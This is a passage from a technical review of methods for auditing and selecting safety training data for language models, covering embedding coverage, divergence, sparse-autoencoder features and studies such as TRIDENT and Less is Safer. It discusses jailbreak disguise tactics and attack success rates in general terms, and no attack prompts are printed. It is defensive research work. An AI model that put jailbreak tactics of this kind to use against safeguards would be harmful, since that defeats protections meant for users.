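The audit should use the final version of the dataset, because filtering can create gaps that an audit of the original prompts would miss. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates refusals and keeps only those that pass a check. Harmful prompts without an accepted refusal drop out of the training data, and these are probably the prompts the model is most likely to answer. The paper's remedies are to retry these prompts while steering the model more strongly towards refusal, or to pair them with a refusal that fits any topic.

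Another choice is whether to embed the responses too. Pandia and colleagues embedded each question together with its answer, using the last layer of the model they were about to train. For safety data, embedding the prompts alone is probably better, because many refusals end in the same stock phrases, which could make unrelated requests look similar.

The choice of embedding model can also change the results. Some embedding models take a written instruction along with the text, and *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that the wording of this instruction can determine which model does best. The researchers could put any of the models they tested at the top of a simulated leaderboard by choosing the instructions. A developer should keep the instruction fixed and repeat the audit with a second embedding model. A gap that appears with only one of the two models may not be real.

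### Prompt length and wording

Texts can have similar embeddings simply because they are long. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to lengths from 10 to 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a language model without special training for comparing texts, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which has such training, it rose more, from 0.452 to 0.612. It stayed nearly flat only with the third model, mpnet.

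Liu and Shu also describe a test that would work for safety data. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated their analysis. The random comments reproduced 81% of an effect that Liu had earlier interpreted as a change in political discussion. An auditor would replace each training prompt with a random reference prompt of similar length. If the replacements leave the same regions empty, length probably explains the gap. To correct for length, they recommend comparing texts only within bands of similar length and then averaging the results.

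Prompt length may have affected the results of *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five public safety datasets. Bennion and colleagues divided the prompts into six clusters and found that the GretelAI dataset concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. These two datasets also have the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. The paper acknowledges that length is a possible confound. Clustering short and long prompts separately would show whether the two datasets still concentrate on those topics.

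Disguised requests are especially hard to embed well. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that many apparent effects of length come from the way models combine the parts of a text into one embedding, and from changes of subject within the text. A jailbreak that hides a short request in a long story is likely to have both problems. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, also found that changes at the start of a document reduced its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end, so jailbreaks with the same opening may form a cluster whatever they ask for. If a plain version of each request exists, as in WildJailbreak, embedding that version avoids these problems, but the disguises then need a separate check for gaps.

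Clusters can also form around a style of phrasing. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, synthetic datasets often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands. Its developers trained a classifier on the words in each example, ignoring their order, and deleted the examples it labelled with high confidence. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The same classifier could be used in an audit. If it separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, the dataset probably lacks harmful questions, harmless commands or harmless uses of alarming words. Deleting examples is riskier because some harms have their own vocabulary, so the classifier could cause even varied examples of them to be removed.

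### Clusters or a radius

Setting a radius involves the same trade-off between coverage and purity as choosing δ in ProbCover. If the radius is too large, the dataset seems to cover topics it lacks, and if it is too small, even a paraphrase of a training prompt counts as a gap. A developer can catch both errors by checking that some paraphrases fall within the radius of each other and that some pairs of different requests do not.

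One radius may not suit every harm. *HarmProfile* (2026) plots harmful outputs from several models and shows tight clusters for hate, privacy and sexual content, but wider, overlapping ones for fraud and illicit activity. These plots are weak evidence of cluster width because they use t-SNE, a method for drawing embeddings in two dimensions. *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset*, a tutorial for the data-checking tool DataEval, warns that t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, even out differences in density, which can hide how tight a cluster is. It recommends principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and preserves relative spread.

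Clustering after this kind of reduction has a similar problem. Bennion and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them, and chose the settings largely by how clearly the clusters separated, so some of the separation they report may come from UMAP.

The number of clusters also matters. Six clusters are enough to compare the general emphasis of five datasets, but far too few to find a missing topic such as forged invoices within fraud. With too many clusters, some will be empty by chance. If a developer draws 100 prompts at random from a reference set with 100 clusters of equal size, about 37 clusters will get no prompts on average. To account for this, a developer can draw several random samples of the dataset's size from the reference set and count how many clusters each leaves empty. The dataset's empty clusters suggest a real gap only if there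 are clearly more of them than in the random samples.

### Coverage and divergence

Suppose the reference set has four clusters, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the dataset's shares are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The dataset reaches two clusters, which contain 70% of the reference prompts, so its coverage is 70%. This figure would be the same if the first cluster had only a single training prompt. Pandia and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the proportions into account:

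divergence = ½ × Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q/m)

Here p is a cluster's share of the reference set, q is its share of the dataset, and m is the average of the two. Each sum is over all clusters, and a share of 0 contributes 0. The divergence is 0 bits when the proportions are identical and 1 bit when the two sets have no cluster in common.

| Cluster | Reference share | Dataset share | Average | Contribution in bits |
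|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The total is about 0.18 bits, but it doesn't show which clusters are missing. A dataset with shares of 0.7, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 has exactly the same divergence and the same 70% coverage, although it lacks only the second cluster. An audit should therefore report each cluster's contribution as well as the total.

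Rare harms are still easy to overlook. An empty cluster adds half its share of the reference set to the divergence, so a harm that makes up 0.1% of the reference set adds only 0.0005 bits when it is missing from the dataset. Serious harms therefore need a separate check, even when they are rare.

Divergence also tends to be higher for small datasets. In the example with 100 clusters, a random sample of 100 prompts has an average divergence of about 0.24 bits, which is higher than that of the dataset in the table with half its clusters missing. Divergences are comparable only between datasets of the same size and with the same clusters.

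### Missing topics and repeated prompts

A topic can have no examples, or hundreds that are nearly identical. The DataEval tutorial shows the difference with photographs from CIFAR-10. Its sample has no frogs or horses and only 30 birds. Every other class has 300 images, but three of these classes have hidden problems.

| Class | Contents | How the problem showed | A similar problem in safety data |
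|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 300 near-copies of one photograph | Spread only 0.16 of that of a typical class | One burglary request in 300 slightly different wordings |
| Cars | 300 blends of the same two photographs | Nearly all the variation in one direction | A template in which only one detail changes |
| Trucks | 200 varied photographs and 100 copies of another | A third of the class in near-identical pairs | A varied topic padded with repeats |

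Counting the images would reveal only the shortage of birds. Finding the missing frogs and horses requires a list of the classes the data should contain, and finding the problems with the ships, cars and trucks requires embeddings. The ships need more variety, the cars need to vary in other ways, and the trucks only need their duplicates removed.

No single measure detected all three. The ships scored 0 for near-duplicates, probably because the measure is designed to detect pairs that are unusually close for their class, and in this class every pair is close. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in measures for text. The sum of all pairwise distances hardly reflects duplicates, because pairs that are far apart dominate it. The average distance to the nearest neighbour penalises duplicates too heavily, because an example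 with an exact copy has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero.

The last step is to read the prompts. Bennion and colleagues had GPT-4 name each cluster from four prompts near its centre. The model was allowed to answer "Other" but never did, so it may have forced some clusters into categories that fit badly. Prompts near the centre are also the most typical, so a person should read some from the edges too.

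### Whether coverage predicts performance

Pandia and colleagues turned to coverage to explain why other selection methods had failed. They began with five scores for the difficulty of a training example:

- perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability;
- confidence, the average probability of the correct answer over the course of training;
- variability, the amount by which that probability changes during training;
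- variance of gradients, which measures how much the example's gradients change during training;
- pointwise V-usable information, which measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the examples that each score ranked as most difficult, using between 1% and 75% of each of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was often the best method. Randomly selected examples also diverged least from the full data, on average, for every dataset and subset size, whereas difficult examples tended to come from a narrower part of the data. To avoid relying on one number of clusters, the researchers averaged the divergence over many clusterings, from two clusters up to as many as there were selected examples.

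Divergence correlated with accuracy for all six combinations of model and dataset, though subset size probably inflates the correlation. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work.

On the Tülu 3 mixture, their cluster sampling had the best score of the six methods in 10 of 15 combinations of test and subset size, though none of the tests measured safety. The largest differences came from selection rules that did much worse than random. With 1% of the data, about 500 examples, models trained on high-variability examples scored 7.5% on a reasoning test and models trained on high-perplexity examples scored 11.5%, compared with 47.4% for random selection and 48.6% for cluster sampling. Choosing the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one didn't improve scores, and it lowered them at small subset sizes.

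Yang and colleagues controlled for size by giving each of their 53 datasets 10,000 examples. They trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset and compared eleven existing diversity measures with the quality of the model's answers to general instructions. Vocabulary measures hardly distinguished good datasets from bad ones. Embedding-based measures did better, but each tended to favour datasets selected by a similar rule.

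They then designed a measure, NovelSum, that adds up the distances between examples but gives the nearest neighbours the most weight and counts distances as larger in dense regions. Its correlation with performance was 0.97, partly because some of the datasets were mostly duplicates and so were easy to tell from the rest. The best selection method was cluster sampling for Llama and k-center for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

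*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that coverage and the amount of information in each example together explain over 70% of the variation in a model's loss on held-out instructions. It calculates coverage after a t-SNE reduction, so the estimate may be inaccurate. The data is again general rather than specific to safety.

### TRIDENT's audit of safety datasets

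In the TRIDENT paper, Wu and colleagues measured six public safety datasets and then tested whether training on broader data made a model safer. The six include Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke a model, WildChat, and WildBreak, from the same project as WildJailbreak. The paper compares them with its own datasets by wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactic.

The results for wording depend on the measure. TRIDENT-Core, the dataset of undisguised requests, has the highest type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It scores 0.18, compared with 0.08 to 0.15 for the others. But *TexComp* (2012), a paper on analysing students' writing, warns that this ratio is unreliable when texts differ in length, and the average prompt length in these datasets ranges from 24 to 63 tokens. When the ratio is calculated over segments of text,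 TRIDENT-Core scores 0.55 and WildBreak 0.56. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting three other measures: how much the texts can be compressed, how often long phrases recur, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts overlap in wording. On Self-BLEU, TRIDENT-Core ties with Anthropic's collection and WildChat.

GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests by malicious intent into 100 categories. TRIDENT-Core was as evenly distributed as a dataset with 74 equally common categories, compared with 34 to 47 for the other datasets. This comparison favours TRIDENT-Core somewhat, because the 100 categories fall under the same 14 broad harms that its developers used to generate it. The developers repeated the comparison with two category lists from other researchers, and TRIDENT-Core was again the most even. On one of these lists, the largest category made up 21% of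 TRIDENT-Core and 29% to 81% of the other datasets.

To compare tactics, the paper reports how often ten common types of disguise appear in each dataset. WildBreak and TRIDENT-Edge, the version of TRIDENT with disguised requests, both use them much more often than Anthropic's collection. WildBreak uses them more evenly than TRIDENT-Edge. Each type appears in at least 16% of WildBreak's prompts, while two appear in fewer than 10% of TRIDENT-Edge's.

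Wu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each dataset and tested it on seven sets of harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest of five harm scores. The attack success rate averaged 38% before this training and 7% after training on TRIDENT-Edge. It averaged 10% after training on WildBreak, the best of the six public datasets. WildBreak gave a lower rate than TRIDENT-Edge on two of the seven tests, and one of the other five used prompts from TRIDENT-Edge.

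Breadth may not be the only reason for the improvement. TRIDENT-Edge includes a disguised version of a request only if that version got past Llama 3.1 8B, so its examples were selected because this same model failed on them. But TRIDENT-Edge also did better than WildBreak in five of six comparisons on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which were not used in the selection. Training on Anthropic's collection reduced the average only to 32%, but comparisons with it are less informative because it kept its original responses, while WildBreak and three other datasets received new ones from the TRIDENT pipeline.

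Experiments that changed one kind of variety at a time give more direct evidence. To test wording, the researchers had a model rewrite the TRIDENT-Core requests in simpler words while keeping their intent. Training on the original requests reduced the average attack success rate from 27% to 12%, while training on the rewritten ones reduced it only to 19%. However, the rewriting may have changed more than vocabulary, for example by making the requests vaguer.

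An experiment on intent compared training on violent and non-violent crime alone with training on all 14 harms, using prompts of similar length. The model trained on only two harms was somewhat safer on those two and less safe on the others. This is good evidence that missing topics matter, but all the test prompts came from TRIDENT-Core, so it does not show how the model would handle requests from another source.

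The differences between tactics were larger. The researchers disguised the same requests with either one method or a mixture of six. Training on a single method reduced the average attack success rate from 37% to between 20% and 24%, and training on the mixture reduced it to 10%. After training on one of the single methods, the rate was 12% on a test that used the same disguise, but 49% on a test that used a different one, slightly worse than the untrained model's 44%. An audit of topics alone would have found no gap in that training data.

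All seven tests consisted of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the broader data increased over-refusal. The paper reports that the trained models became more helpful on general instructions, but a model can answer those well and still refuse pseudo-harmful requests.

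## Checking a safety dataset with a model's internal features

An embedding mixes a prompt's subject with its length, style and other properties. With a sparse autoencoder, a developer can separate some of these properties and count only those that concern safety. Two studies from 2026 built safety datasets this way. In *Qwen-Scope*, researchers wrote new examples for safety features that the existing data never activated. Li and colleagues selected prompts from existing datasets to cover as many safety features as possible. In both studies, models trained on these datasets refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen or untargeted data. The evidence that they also gave fewer harmful answers is much weaker.

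### From internal activity to features

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, this list has 4,096 numbers, and it is hard to tell from them what the prompt is about. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer one, with about 65,000 numbers for this model, of which all but a few are zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature. The conversion and its reverse are simple:

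z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

Here x is the model's activity at one token, z contains the strength of each feature, and x̂ is an approximation of x built from the features. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. The function f makes z sparse. In Qwen-Scope, it keeps the 50 or 100 largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. *Less is Enough* collected the ten short passages that activated each feature most strongly and used GPT-4o-mini to identify what they had in common. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob, another to questions about cheating in exams, and a third to the word "According". An audit of safety data would count the features for robbery and cheating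 and ignore the one for "According".

Some features separate harmful from harmless text well. The Qwen researchers looked for features that were active more often in toxic texts than in clean ones, and classified a new text as toxic if any of a few such features activated. This rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 in English. The features found in English also worked well on Russian and French text, but less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. An audit of a multilingual dataset may therefore need a separate list of features for each language.

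### Counting covered features

A feature's strength varies from token to token, so researchers usually take its highest value anywhere in the prompt. If this value is above a threshold, often zero, the prompt activates the feature. Feature coverage is then

coverage = safety-relevant features that at least one example activates / all safety-relevant features

Suppose the relevant features are fraud, forged documents, self-harm, explosives and stalking. A dataset has 300 prompts about fraud, one of which also mentions forged documents, and one prompt about stalking. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and the gaps are self-harm and explosives. Adding another 300 prompts about fraud alone would leave coverage at 60%.

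Qwen-Scope lists every feature whose description a language model judged relevant to safety. *Less is Enough* lists only relevant features that are also active in a reference set. This leaves out features that never occur in realistic requests, but it also misses any harm absent from the reference set.

Features can also show which of two datasets is broader. *Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks by the share of one benchmark's features that another also activates. The competition problems in MATH activated 63% of the features activated by the school-level word problems in GSM8K, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's features. A developer could compare a safety dataset with a set of test requests in the same way.

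A coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. One synthetic dataset in *Less is Enough* covered 81.8% of its target features at a threshold of 0, 45.8% at 1 and 40.7% at 2. The Qwen researchers used a threshold of 0, the easiest of the three to meet.

Coverage ignores how often a feature activates. *Less is Enough* tested whether this matters by weighting each feature by its frequency or its strength, then training classifiers to detect toxic queries. Each classifier's score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the classifier ranks toxic queries above harmless ones. The scores were 62.6 with plain coverage, 61.7 with frequency weights and 63.0 with strength weights, and these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. But the dataset had only about 200 new examples for 214 missing features, so the features could hardly differ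 in frequency. Increasing the number of examples per feature from one to as many as five kept improving the classifier, though by less each time, so one example per missing feature is useful but probably not enough.

### Writing examples for missing features

The safety study in *Qwen-Scope* used features from layer 30 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. It had five steps:

1. Take a sample of WildJailbreak that includes all four of its types of prompt, and record which features it activates.
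2. List the safety-relevant features that the sample never activates.
3. For each missing feature, have GPT-4 write a plain request based on the feature's description, then one or more disguised versions.
4. Generate a response, mostly with GPT-3.5. Harmful requests get a refusal and harmless ones a helpful answer.
5. Keep the example only if its prompt activates the intended feature.

The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features because of the last step. Random sampling from WildJailbreak raised coverage slowly because it seldom picked up rare features. Safety examples generated without targets also left many features uncovered.

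To find out whether this coverage was worth having, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, with different safety data added.

| Safety data | Unsafe rate (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 from WildJailbreak | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
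| 200,000 from WildJailbreak | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 generated without targets | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 for missing features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

With 8,000 safety examples, writing half of them to target missing features raised accuracy to 77.75%, from 72.00% without targeting. Over-refusal of harmless requests fell from 36.0% to 20.5%, but the unsafe rate rose from 20.0% to 24.0%. Accuracy here is 100 minus the average of these two error rates. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a developer who considered a harmful answer more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary refusal would prefer the untargeted data.

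The rise in the unsafe rate could be chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that the test had about 200 prompts of each kind. If so, there were eight more unsafe answers and 31 fewer over-refusals. The fall in over-refusal is much harder to explain by chance in the choice of test prompts, but training may also add randomness. Over-refusal rose from 34.5% to 43.0% when the number of WildJailbreak examples increased from 8,000 to 40,000, then fell to 21.5% at 120,000, with no obvious reason for the reversal.

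The 120,000-example run used 15 times as many safety examples as the targeted mixture but was only one percentage point more accurate. Its unsafe rate was lower (21.0% compared with 24.0%), and its over-refusal rate was slightly higher (21.5% compared with 20.5%).

The experiment doesn't show why over-refusal fell. The researchers balanced harmful and harmless examples in the training mixture, so a larger share of harmless examples is an unlikely explanation. Generating the prompts and responses with Gemini 3 Flash instead gave similar results, so the style of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is also an unlikely cause. The harmless examples written for rare features may have resembled harmful requests more closely, and so taught the model more about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

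### Whether feature coverage predicts performance

*Less is Enough* tests this question most directly, using toxicity classifiers evaluated on 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of them toxic. Across training sets from different generation methods, the classifier's score had a correlation of 0.95 with feature coverage but only a weak correlation with the average distance between embeddings. All the methods produced the same number of examples, so dataset size can't explain the 0.95 correlation, whereas it might explain the result in the clustering study by Pandia, Misra and Ettinger.

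The researchers also varied coverage directly. Classifiers trained on new examples for 30%, 60% and 100% of the missing features scored 45.6, 46.6 and 49.1. Scores also rose with coverage when the total number of new examples stayed at 200. These results are better evidence than a correlation would be that coverage itself improves the classifier.

In another experiment, they grouped the model's raw internal activity into clusters and wrote examples for poorly covered clusters instead of for missing features. The classifier scored 45.6 with these examples, compared with 50.6 with examples based on randomly chosen features and 62.6 with examples based on missing ones. Features seem to be better targets than clusters, at least for writing new examples. One reason may be that a feature's description is more specific than a cluster's, so a language model can more easily write an example that fits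 it.

However, a toxicity classifier only has to recognise harm. A language model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, and it will refuse many harmless requests if it refuses every request it associates with harm.

### Selecting prompts by the features they add

Li and colleagues worked with LlamaScope, a public sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They identified safety features by comparing how often each feature activates in safety data and in Alpaca:

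score = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(g / (1 − g))

Here s is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature, and g is the share of Alpaca prompts that do. Each logarithm is a log-odds. The formula above omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a positive score counts as safety-related.

The log-odds give more weight to rare features than a simple difference would. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of Alpaca prompts scores about 3.0, while one active in 50% and 48.1% scores only 0.08, although the difference is 1.9 percentage points in both cases. This extra weight only affects how the method breaks ties between prompts. The method decides which features count by the sign of the score, which is positive whenever s is larger than g.

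Features about biological weapons, pornography and sexual assault scored among the highest, and features for punctuation and programming syntax scored lowest. The researchers checked the top 50 by hand and classed 40 as safety-related. One of the other ten was labelled "words related to pedicure and related beauty treatments", and may have scored highly because it responds to the letters that "pedicure" shares with "pedophilia". Features lower on the list are probably less closely related to safety. The method counted 54,390 features as safety-related, or 70% of those activated by the prompts in TRIDENT-Edge, the disguised half of the TRIDENT data.

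The selection adds one prompt at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

newly covered safety features / number of words in the prompt

Dividing by length keeps the rule from favouring long jailbreaks. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text in Alpaca and the number of features it activates. Favouring long texts may be acceptable for everyday instructions. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects such data by raw neuron activity and is designed to favour instructions with many activation patterns.

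Li and colleagues show two prompts from the first step of the selection. In the prompt ranked 8th, which has 17 words, the user asks whether their corporate fraud will escape justice and which legal loopholes might help. It activates features for loopholes, financial misconduct and human rights abuses. The prompt ranked 18,773rd has 212 words and is about designing an algorithm to justify violent protests. Most of it is harmless background, and the user makes the same request three times.

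### Five selection rules compared

To test the selection rule, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, the undisguised half of TRIDENT, in five different ways:

- at random;
- by adding as few new features as possible, which they call anti-greedy;
- by k-means clustering of text embeddings, taking representative prompts from each cluster;
- by adding as many new safety features as possible (greedy);
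- by adding as many new safety features per word as possible (per-word greedy).

They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. The model had learned from Alpaca to follow instructions but had no safety training. The table gives the unsafe rate (%) on six sets of harmful requests, with the average added.

| Test | Random | Anti-greedy | K-means | Greedy | Per-word greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
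| HarmEval | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 5.82 | 0.55 |
| S-Eval, plain | 8.02 | 6.82 | 7.46 | 9.25 | 6.35 |
| S-Eval, jailbreaks | 24.34 | 26.36 | 24.41 | 16.91 | 17.31 |
| SALAD-Bench, plain | 3.49 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 4.41 | 2.23 |
| SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | 19.68 | 21.76 | 17.76 | 11.78 | 10.02 |
| Jailbreak-Distillation | 21.29 | 20.00 | 19.35 | 17.42 | 16.77 |
| Average | 13.1 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

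Per-word greedy selection was best on five of the six tests and reduced the average unsafe rate by about a third compared with random selection. K-means was only slightly better than random.

The results give less support to the idea that coverage explains the improvement. Anti-greedy selection, which deliberately keeps coverage low, did better than random selection on three of the six tests and about as well on average. The budget limited the number of examples, not words, so plain greedy selection should have covered at least as many features as the per-word rule, but it had the highest unsafe rate on three tests.

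Prompt length probably explains part of this pattern. The anti-greedy rule probably favours short prompts, unlike plain greedy selection, and its model did better than the greedy model on plain requests but worse on most jailbreaks. But the per-word rule also favours short prompts, and its model had a far lower unsafe rate on jailbreaks than the anti-greedy model (10.0% compared with 21.8% on SALAD-Bench). This comparison is the best sign in the table that a wide range of safety features is useful in itself.

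Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The rates on Jailbreak-Distillation correspond to a test of 155 prompts, so random and per-word selection differ by seven answers. Li and colleagues tried 108 combinations of training settings and chose one partly because it made the differences between datasets clear. They didn't measure over-refusal in this experiment, so the safer models may also have refused more harmless requests.

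### The 2,400-example dataset

The final dataset, Less is Safer, combines 1,200 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge with 1,200 harmless ones to limit over-refusal. Li and colleagues selected the harmless prompts from OR-Bench with the same per-word rule. Gemini 3 Flash then made them harder by rewriting each one until a safety classifier flagged it but a second copy of Gemini still judged it harmless. In one case, the judge rejected a question about tracking a public official's private schedule and accepted a new version about following the official's public appearances. A professional annotator approved 91% of a sample of 200 rewritten prompts.

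The researchers compared the dataset with three others, each used both in full and as a random sample of 2,400 examples. They kept the training settings the same and tested two models, the Alpaca-trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The table shows the average unsafe rate over six tests, the average over-refusal rate over five, and the F1 score that combines them.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe (%) | Qwen: over-refusal (%) | Qwen: F1 |
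|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.32 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 87.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.34 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 76.91 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 67.84 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 77.25 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 71.46 | 10.2 | 33.2 | 76.63 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 66.96 | 2.8 | 40.3 | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 65.48 | 3.9 | 37.4 | 75.83 |
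| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 79.38 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 79.67 |

Less is Safer has the highest F1 on both models. Its lead over the random TRIDENT sets of the same size comes entirely from less over-refusal. Models trained with it gave more harmful answers than those trained on either TRIDENT set, about twice as many for Qwen. Since the TRIDENT sets contain no harmless requests, the comparison mostly shows the benefit of adding harmless requests.

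Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model on each kind of data alone, using 2,400 examples each time to keep the size the same. Training on the safety data alone gave an F1 of 60.26, an unsafe rate of 2.1% and an over-refusal rate of 56.5%. Training on the harmless data alone gave an F1 of 76.96, an unsafe rate of 27.4% and an over-refusal rate of 18.1%. Training on both together gave an F1 of 82.32.

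The safety-only run and the random TRIDENT-Edge set draw their examples from the same pool, so comparing them also tests the selection method directly. Selection by features gave an unsafe rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for random selection, and an over-refusal rate of 56.5%, compared with 52.0%. The per-word rule's large advantage on TRIDENT-Core almost disappeared here, probably in part because random examples from TRIDENT-Edge already brought the unsafe rate so low that little was left to gain. For this pool and budget, there is no good evidence that choosing the harmful examples by their features improved the model.

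Choosing the harmless examples by their features may have helped more, but the experiments don't isolate this. A fair test would compare Less is Safer with a dataset that has the same proportions and rewriting but starts from randomly chosen prompts.

Less is Safer compares better with the full WildJailbreak dataset, with lower unsafe and over-refusal rates on both models. However, Li and colleagues based their method for writing harmless prompts on one from the project that produced FalseReject, one of the five over-refusal tests. Llama refused 10.5% of the FalseReject prompts after training on Less is Safer, compared with 48.7% after training on WildJailbreak. Leaving this test out puts WildJailbreak ahead on Llama, with an F1 of 82.4 compared with 79.5 for Less is Safer. On Qwen, Less is Safer stays ahead, with 86.1 compared with 83.8.

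Performance on prompts like the training data was a poor guide to performance on the public tests. While deciding on the proportions, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,200 examples of each kind. On held-out prompts from the same sources, it had an unsafe rate of 1.1% and an over-refusal rate of 1.4%. On the public tests, the rates for the final dataset were 4.4% and 27.7%.

### Costs

Computing the features took 10.7 milliseconds per prompt on one Nvidia H20 GPU, compared with 15.5 milliseconds for k-means with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters. For a pool of 19,000 prompts, that is about three and a half minutes compared with about five, so speed is hardly a reason to prefer either method.

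Li and colleagues report 289 GPU-hours for training on WildJailbreak and 11.5 for TRIDENT-Core. Both figures are for the original training recipes, and the WildJailbreak recipe includes a large set of general instructions. WildJailbreak has 109 times as many examples as Less is Safer, and its recipe uses 292 times as many GPU-hours. The 0.99 GPU-hour figure for Less is Safer also leaves out the search for training settings and the repeated calls to Gemini.

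If a model has no public sparse autoencoder, the developer has to train one. In *Less is Enough*, training one with 65,536 features took 4.4 hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 18 GPU-hours. The autoencoder only has to be trained once and can then be used to check any number of datasets.

### Errors in the features and their labels

Nobody can check the labels of 65,000 features by hand, so audits rely on samples. In *Less is Enough*, two annotators reviewed features that GPT-4o-mini had judged relevant to toxicity. They agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were not, and the rest were unclear. The sample contained only features that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, so the review couldn't measure how many relevant ones it had missed. Missing a relevant feature is the more serious error, because a feature left off the list can't be identified as a gap in the dataset.

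Moderate labeling errors lowered the toxicity classifier's score only modestly. Reversing 20% of the relevance labels reduced the score from 62.6 to 59.7, and giving 20% of the features another feature's description reduced it to 58.9.

A more selective list of features isn't necessarily better either. Li and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to classify 129,130 features by their descriptions, and it marked 11,470 as safety-related. TRIDENT-Edge activates 8,718 of these. The log-odds score had picked out 7,509 of the same features, along with about 47,000 others. Rebuilding the dataset with DeepSeek's list hardly changed the unsafe rates, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% on Llama and from 15.9% to 18.8% on Qwen. Features that look irrelevant to safety may therefore help in choosing varied harmless prompts, though newly rewritten prompts in the rebuilt dataset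 may account for some of the difference.

Other errors arise in the autoencoder itself. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labelling fails, describes two of them. In feature splitting, several features share one concept, so an audit counts that concept several times towards coverage. In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in arbitrary cases where another feature activates instead. An audit could then report a gap for a topic that the dataset contains.

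Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also produces partly different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features, the ones that reappear, are easier to interpret. Descriptions of unstable features mention word fragments 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A language model could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. An auditor could use this method to discard doubtful features before counting gaps.

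Li and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with a version of LlamaScope they had trained further on safety data. The new dataset shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the original. The F1 score fell from 82.32 to 79.39 on Llama and rose from 87.09 to 87.97 on Qwen. Very different selections can thus produce similar models, so errors in individual features may matter little. The result also suggests that the exact choice of examples matters less than the mix of harmful and harmless ones.

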